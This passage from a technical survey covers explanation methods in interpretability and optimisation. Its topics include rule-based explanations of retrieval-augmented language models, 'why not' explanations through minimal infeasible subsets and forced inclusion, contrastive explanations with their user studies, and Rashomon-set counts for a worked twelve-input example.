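The digit network has 10,479 parameters. Companies generally don't publish the size of their most advanced models, but GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion, about 17 million times as many. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers remain limited for state-of-the-art models. Larger models would also need more checks. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so testing every group of up to three would take about 500,000 checks, each on a network much larger than the digit network.

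The stability certificates are easier to scale because they don't need a verifier. They take about 2.4 times as long as running the discovery method once. Anani and colleagues expect them to work on larger language models, but GPT-2 small is the largest they tested.

### Rules about retrieved documents

A method that looks only at a model's inputs and outputs avoids most of this problem. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2025) studies language models that receive documents from a search system along with the user's question. It explains their outputs with rules such as "whenever document 2 is included, the model recommends an ineffective treatment". These rules must hold for every combination of the retrieved documents, whereas rules from Anchors may have a precision of 95%.

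If the search returns three documents, document 2 can appear in four combinations: alone, with document 1, with document 3, or with both. One combination that leads to an effective treatment refutes the rule, but confirming the rule requires checking all four. With ten documents, confirming a rule about one of them requires 512 checks.

Rorseth and colleagues reduce the work by starting with all the documents and gradually removing them. Suppose there are four documents, and the model recommends an effective treatment when it receives only the first three. This result refutes the rule for those three documents together and the rules for any one or two of them, because each of those rules would have had to hold for this combination. Only rules that include document 4 remain possible.

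Tests with GPT-5 mini on 50 factual questions used ten documents, which gave 1,024 possible combinations. Finding every rule about including documents took about 500 model calls, and finding every rule about omitting them took about 250. With more than ten documents, a complete search can become impractical, however small the model is.

A confirmed rule applies to one question and one set of retrieved documents, so adding another document could break it. The model may also give different answers to the same prompt, and the second model that Rorseth and colleagues used to assess some answers may give different judgements of the same answer. If either produced an unusual result in one check out of 1,000, a search would wrongly reject about 40% of valid rules that need 512 checks.

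## How can one explain to a person why a rule was left out?

Someone who sees the explanation "B OR C" in the twelve-input example might ask why rule A was left out, since A has a higher IoU on its own than B or C. The proof that no pair beats "B OR C" justifies leaving A out, but it covers all ten explanations at once and gives no reason specific to A.

A useful answer depends on why the rule is missing. There are at least six possible reasons:

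| Reason | Example | What the person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| It was never in the candidate pool | A rule E, covering inputs 4, 5 and 6, would give "B OR E" a perfect score, but the pool contains only A to D | how the method chose the pool |
| The search dropped it early | A greedy search starts with A, returns "A OR B", and never tries "B OR C" | that the rule may belong to a better explanation |
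| It breaks a constraint | A user forbids explanations that cover input 8, which excludes D | which constraints conflict |
| Other rules already cover its cases | With three rules allowed, adding A to "B OR C" changes no outputs | which rules cover its inputs |
| It lost on score | With two rules allowed, the best pair containing A has a lower IoU than "B OR C" | the metric, the best alternative and the margin |
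| It tied | By accuracy, "A OR B" and "B OR C" both score 11/12 | that either would do, and how the method chose |

Rule A accounts for the last three rows, because the reason for its absence changes with the length limit and the metric.

People can easily mistake a rule that the method never tried for one that scored badly. This could happen with the suppressing tokens that Friedman and colleagues' candidate pool tends to leave out. If a greedy search returns "A OR B" and a user asks about C, the answer "C scored lower" would be false, because the search never scored "B OR C", which is better than "A OR B".

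### Rules that are present but did not apply

A user may also ask why a rule had no effect on one particular input. This is a different question, because the rule is in the model and the search has nothing to do with it. Often the answer is just the condition that the input failed to meet. In an ordered list, however, the first rule that covers an input decides the output, so a rule can have no effect even when the input meets all its conditions. Suppose a lender uses this list:

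1. past bankruptcy → refuse
2. job → approve
3. otherwise → refuse

An applicant with a job and a past bankruptcy meets the condition of rule 2, but rule 1 has already decided the case.

Earlier rules matter even when they don't fire. When an applicant has a job and has never been bankrupt, rule 2 fires, but "you have a job" does not fully explain the decision, because the lender refuses some people with jobs. The full reason is "no past bankruptcy AND job", and the bankruptcy condition comes from an earlier rule that did not fire. A default output depends on all the rules above it. CORELS's list for reoffending has three rules that predict reoffending, so anyone who gets the default prediction needs to know that none of the three applied. An explanation can leave out an earlier rule if that rule has the same output as the one that fired, or if no input could meet the conditions of both.

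### Forcing the missing item back in

A direct way to find out why a rule in the pool was left out of the result is to require it and solve the problem again. *Why Not?* (Khan, 2026) does this for satellite schedules. Customers request images of places on Earth, and a solver chooses which requests to accept, given each satellite's path, storage, and chances to send data to the ground. When an operator asks why a request is missing, the program adds a constraint that the schedule must include it.

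If no schedule can meet the new constraint, the program looks for a minimal infeasible subset, which is a set of constraints that cannot all be met, though dropping any one would make it possible to meet the rest. The program removes the constraints one at a time and puts a constraint back only if the problem becomes solvable without it.

If a schedule with the request exists, the request was left out because including it would lower the score. The program then finds the best such schedule and reports which other requests it displaces and how much the score falls.

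Khan's test had three satellites, ten requests and one ground station, in Svalbard. Two satellites never passed within reach of the station, so they could not send images down. The third could reach it, but had 1.6 GB of free storage when each image needed 1.8 GB. The solver accepted one request and rejected two on score, and the other seven were impossible. For three of those seven, the conflict arose because the first two satellites had no link to the ground and the third had too little storage.

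Khan compared these answers with those of a simpler method, which considers each opportunity to take an image separately and reports what blocks the most promising one. For the three requests with two causes, it reported the missing link but not the lack of storage. Removing either obstacle makes these requests possible, so the operator would only have missed another, perhaps cheaper, solution. The incomplete answers would not have led to corrections that have no effect, which is the danger Khan warns about. The simpler method made a more serious mistake on two other requests, where the lack of storage was enough to block the image. It also reported the missing link as a cause, so an operator might have paid for another ground station and gained nothing. The comparison rests on a single test case that Khan designed, and no operators took part.

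A minimal infeasible subset, like an irreducible reason, is not always the smallest one, although Khan describes it as the smallest. Suppose a request is incompatible with constraints 1 and 2 together, and also with constraints 3, 4 and 5 together. A program that removes constraint 1 first will report the longer conflict. If an operator then relaxed constraint 3, constraints 1 and 2 would still block the request.

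### The answer for rule A

Only four explanations contain A:

| Explanation | IoU | Loss compared with "B OR C" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4/6 | 0.190 |
| A OR B | 5/6 | 0.024 |
| A OR C | 5/7 | 0.143 |
| A OR D | 5/7 | 0.143 |

Explanations that include rule A are possible, but they all score lower than the chosen one. The best of them, "A OR B", replaces rule C with A and lowers the IoU from 6/7 to 5/6, a loss of 1/42. It would correct the error on input 7 but would then miss input 6.

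Another step in Khan's method doesn't work well here. To keep the answer short, it leaves out any displaced item that could have stayed alongside the forced one. Since "A OR C" is a permitted pair, this step would leave out C and report that A displaces nothing, even though either B or C has to go. The step checks only whether a combination is possible and ignores its score.

A loss of 1/42 is small enough for a minor change to reverse the result. If C wrongly covered one more input, "B OR C" would fall to 6/8, and "A OR B" would be the best pair. A different metric can also change it. On accuracy the two pairs tie, and on precision "A OR B" wins by 0.143. (Precision alone would not single out "A OR B", because A and B each have perfect precision without the other.)

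"A was not good enough" would therefore be a misleading answer. A better answer would be: "The best pair with A is 'A OR B', which has an IoU of 0.833, compared with 0.857 for 'B OR C'. 'A OR B' avoids the error on input 7 but misses input 6, so you may prefer it if wrongly covered inputs matter more to you than missed ones."

### From "why not A?" to "why is nothing better?"

A related approach looks for a conflict even when the missing item is possible. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur, 2026) surveys explanations for answer set programming, in which a user describes a problem in logical rules and a solver finds the solutions. Users sometimes ask why the solver reported a particular solution as optimal. No method exists specifically for this question, but one can add the requirement that a solution be strictly better than the reported one. This makes the problem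 impossible to solve, and existing methods can then explain why.

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2025) use a similar idea in *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* to explain why an item is missing. They require the solution to include the item and to score at least as well as the best one, then look for a minimal infeasible subset of the constraints. If there is no conflict, a solution with the item ties the best score. If the conflict doesn't involve the score requirement, the item breaks a constraint. If it does, they conclude that the item lost on score.

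For rule A, the conflict consists of three requirements:

- The explanation includes A.
- It has at most two rules.
- Its IoU is at least 6/7.

Any two of these can hold together, but not all three. An IoU of 6/7 requires covering all six inputs, which means including C to cover input 6 and either B or D to cover input 1. That leaves no room for A. This is arguably a better explanation than the margin of 1/42, because it identifies the inputs that caused A to be left out.

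The method is also fast, because it doesn't have to find the best alternative. In later tests on project schedules, finding the conflict took a median of 3.3 seconds, compared with 31.2 seconds for solving the original problem. However, the method doesn't show how much the item would worsen the score. It can also give the wrong reason. A solver usually returns only one conflict, and an item that breaks a constraint may also be part of a separate conflict that involves the score. If the solver returns that one, the user will think the item was possible but would have worsened the score too much. Solving once without the score requirement, as Khan does, avoids this mistake.

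### How "why" and "why not" are related

A list of conflicting requirements also shows what would have to change for a rule to be included. Rule A could be included if the explanation were allowed a third rule, or if the user accepted a lower IoU.

*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this connection for individual predictions. A "why" explanation is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction, which is the same as an irreducible sufficient reason. A "why not" explanation is a minimal set of features whose values would have to change to get a different prediction. Each "why" explanation is a minimal hitting set of all the "why not" explanations, meaning that it contains at least one feature from every "why not" explanation and no unnecessary features. The same holds with "why" and "why not"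 swapped.

One of their examples is a model that predicts whether someone will read or skip a text. It predicts "skip" if the text is long. If the text is short, it predicts "read", unless the text is a follow-up by an unknown author. Suppose the text is short, starts a new thread, and has a known author:

| "Why read?" | "Why not skip?" |
|---|---|
| short AND new thread | change the length |
| short AND known author | change both the thread and the author |

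Each explanation on the left shares a feature with each one on the right. Ignatiev and colleagues state that "short AND new thread" is the only "why" explanation in this case, but their own theorem shows that it can't be the only one. If it were, changing the thread alone would be enough to make the model predict "skip", but the model also predicts "read" for short follow-ups by known authors.

The theorem is about feature values, but it follows from an older result about any set of conflicting constraints. The minimal ways to resolve the conflicts are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal conflicts, and vice versa. The result therefore also applies to a missing rule if the search problem is written as a set of constraints. Someone who knows every minimal conflict can then work out every minimal way to get the rule included, which gives a way to check completeness.

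### Comparing two explanations directly

"Why not A?" often means "why this explanation and not the one I expected?" *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) defines an answer to such questions as a statement specific to the first option, a corresponding statement specific to the second, and a context that both share. The best answer has the shortest total length, and if several are equally short, the one with the most shared context is best. If someone asks why one animal is a cat and another is a dog, "cannot fly" belongs in the context, if anywhere, because it is true of both.

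They have a version for comparing two formulas, which we can apply to "B OR C" and "A OR B". If A, B and C are treated as unrelated conditions, one answer is:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Shared context | B does not cover the input, and A and C do not both cover it |
| Covered only by "B OR C" | C covers the input |
| Covered only by "A OR B" | A covers the input |

On the twelve actual inputs, the first case applies to inputs 6 and 7, and the second never occurs. Rule A covers nothing that "B OR C" misses, so its only advantage over C is that it leaves out input 7. But the comparison doesn't show which of the two inputs is an error, so a user would still need the reference to know which explanation is better. Finding the shortest answer is also hard in general. Geibinger and colleagues prove that the problem is Σ₂-complete for ordinary propositional logic.

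### Listing every failed attempt

Database researchers have studied the similar problem of explaining why an expected answer is missing from a query's results. They call these explanations why-not provenance. In an example from *PUG* (Lee, Ludäscher and Glavic, 2018), a query looks for pairs of cities that have no direct train between them but are connected with one change. A traveller asks why the results don't include Seattle to New York. The program tries each of the four cities in the database as the place to change and explains why each attempt fails. For example, changing in Washington DC fails because there is no train there from Seattle and none from there to New York.

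The list is complete only because the program considers just the cities in the database and the query. It is also more thorough than a traveller would want, because it includes changing trains in Seattle or New York, the two ends of the journey.

The four-row table of explanations containing A is the same kind of answer. It lists every way of including A, and each one scores less than 6/7. Such a list soon becomes too long to read. With the 1,198 concepts and three connectives that La Rosa and Gilpin considered, about 39 million formulas of up to three concepts contain any given concept.

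Lee and colleagues distinguish two shorter kinds of answer in earlier work. One identifies the step in the query that removed the missing result, and the other identifies data that would have to be added for the result to appear. Both kinds can be adapted to rules. If a beam search dropped a rule, the useful answer is the step at which it did so. If a rule lost narrowly, it may be more useful to know what change in the data would have reversed the outcome, such as one more error by C.

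### Turning a conflict into text

A list of constraints is hard to read, so some researchers use a language model to turn it into ordinary prose. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, tested this on project schedules and on degree plans from an Australian university. In one degree plan, a student asks why Programming Fundamentals is not in semester 4. The request conflicts with a set of eight constraints. Students must take Operating Systems Programming, which is offered only in autumn and requires one of two other courses first. Those two are offered only in spring, and both require Programming Fundamentals. A student who took Programming Fundamentals in semester 4, in spring, could take one of those two courses in semester 6 at the earliest, and the degree would end before Operating Systems Programming was offered again.

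The question "Why not semester 3?" has a different answer, because a plan with the course in semester 3 is just as good. When the researchers gave a language model only the plan and the data, it wrongly answered that semester 3 would violate the prerequisite timing of courses scheduled earlier in the plan. The answer apparently rested on the student's assumption that there must be a reason. The researchers' own method finds no conflict, so it correctly reports a tie.

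They then compared two ways of giving the conflict to GPT-4o, a leading model when they ran the tests in March 2025: a plain list of the constraints, and a list that also specified which constraints were connected because they involved the same decisions. With the connections, the model's text mentioned 84% of the reasons for degree plans and 85% for projects, compared with 64% and 69% with the plain list. The difference came from longer conflicts, since the model could handle conflicts with fewer than five reasons without the connections. Newer models may need less help with the longer ones.

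Mentioning more reasons doesn't necessarily make a text easier to use. The explanations of degree plans scored about 21 on the Gunning fog index, which estimates how many years of education a reader needs. That is well above the level of the undergraduates who would read the explanations, though long course titles may have inflated the score. Lera-Leri and colleagues plan a study with students but have not yet run it.

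### What users thought of contrastive explanations

Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions*, did test such explanations on people. Their method also forces the missing item in, but it can be set to change as little else as possible. Suppose Alice asks why a shared storage depot has no room for her bed. A short answer gives only the loss in score, which is 2 points. A full answer lists the changes: Alice's bed, worth 2 points to her, would replace Bob's, worth 4 to him.

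In the first study, 207 computer science students each saw two or three decisions that were very unfavourable to them, about storage, task allocation, wedding seating or vehicle routes. They then received the short answer, the full answer, or the sentence "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated". They rated each explanation from 1 to 5:

| Task | "Sorry" | Score loss only | Full list of changes |
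|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 1.64 | 2.95 | 3.17 |
| Task allocation | 1.97 | 2.92 | 3.00 |
| Wedding seating | 1.65 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| Vehicle routes | 2.16 | 2.87 | 3.63 |

Both real explanations also made people more satisfied with the decision and less inclined to complain than the apology did. The results are some evidence against Lera-Leri and colleagues' view that explanations should avoid numerical comparisons. A single number did nearly as well as the full list for storage and task allocation, but people clearly preferred the list for seating and routes, where one change affects many others.

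A second study, with 40 people, compared the full list with counterfactual explanations, which describe how the user's own preferences would have had to differ. For storage, average satisfaction with the decision rose from 1.37 to 2.68 with the list and to 2.19 with the counterfactual. For seating, it fell slightly from 3.23, to 3.09 with the list and 3.00 with the counterfactual. Zehtabi and colleagues nevertheless report that the study confirmed their hypothesis that the list improves satisfaction more than the counterfactual does. The desire to complain about the seating fell by almost the same amount with both explanations.

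These ratings don't show whether people understood the decisions. The researchers checked that participants understood the task, but not whether they could tell a correct explanation from a false one. A persuasive but false explanation might have reduced complaints just as much. Explanations also shouldn't discourage people from making justified complaints.

### Can people use a proof?

A proof of optimality can be correct but useless as an explanation. A search log may have millions of lines, and even a short conflict may mean little to someone who doesn't know the constraints. Eiter and colleagues write that it is unclear how to present minimal conflicts or proof logs to non-experts. They mention one success, in product configuration software, where the conflicts are easy to translate into plain language.

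One suggestion is to look for a single fact that makes the result obvious. If someone can't colour a map with three colours, for example, it may be because four of the countries all border one another. Pointing out those four countries explains the failure much better than a list of failed colourings. In the twelve-input example, the corresponding fact is that only C covers input 6. But no one yet knows how to find such facts automatically.

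A simpler solution is to compare the result with one named alternative. The user then has to understand only two explanations, and can check both scores. But this works only if the alternative is fair. "B OR C" beats "A OR D" by 0.143, which makes A look like a poor rule, but it beats "A OR B" by only 0.024. Someone still has to prove that "A OR B" is the best alternative containing A, by searching all the others or ruling them out, even if the user never reads the proof.

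Another option is to report how often a rule appears among explanations that are nearly as good as the best, which form the Rashomon set. For the twelve-input example, the counts are:

| Largest permitted loss in IoU | Explanations | With A | With B | With C | With D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

When the permitted loss is 0.15 or more, rule A appears in more of these explanations than any other rule, although it is missing from the best one. A user who saw this would not conclude that A is a bad rule.

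The closest existing tool in the survey by Eiter and colleagues is fasp, which lets users explore facets, meaning items that appear in some solutions but not all. Users can require or forbid each facet and see which solutions remain. In the two explanations within 0.03 of the best, A and C are facets, B appears in both, and D appears in neither. Requiring A leaves only "A OR B".

The counts need careful interpretation because they depend on the permitted loss and on what else is in the pool. If the pool also contained an exact copy of A under another name, three explanations would be within 0.03 of the best, and A would appear in one of three instead of one of two, though it would be just as useful as before.
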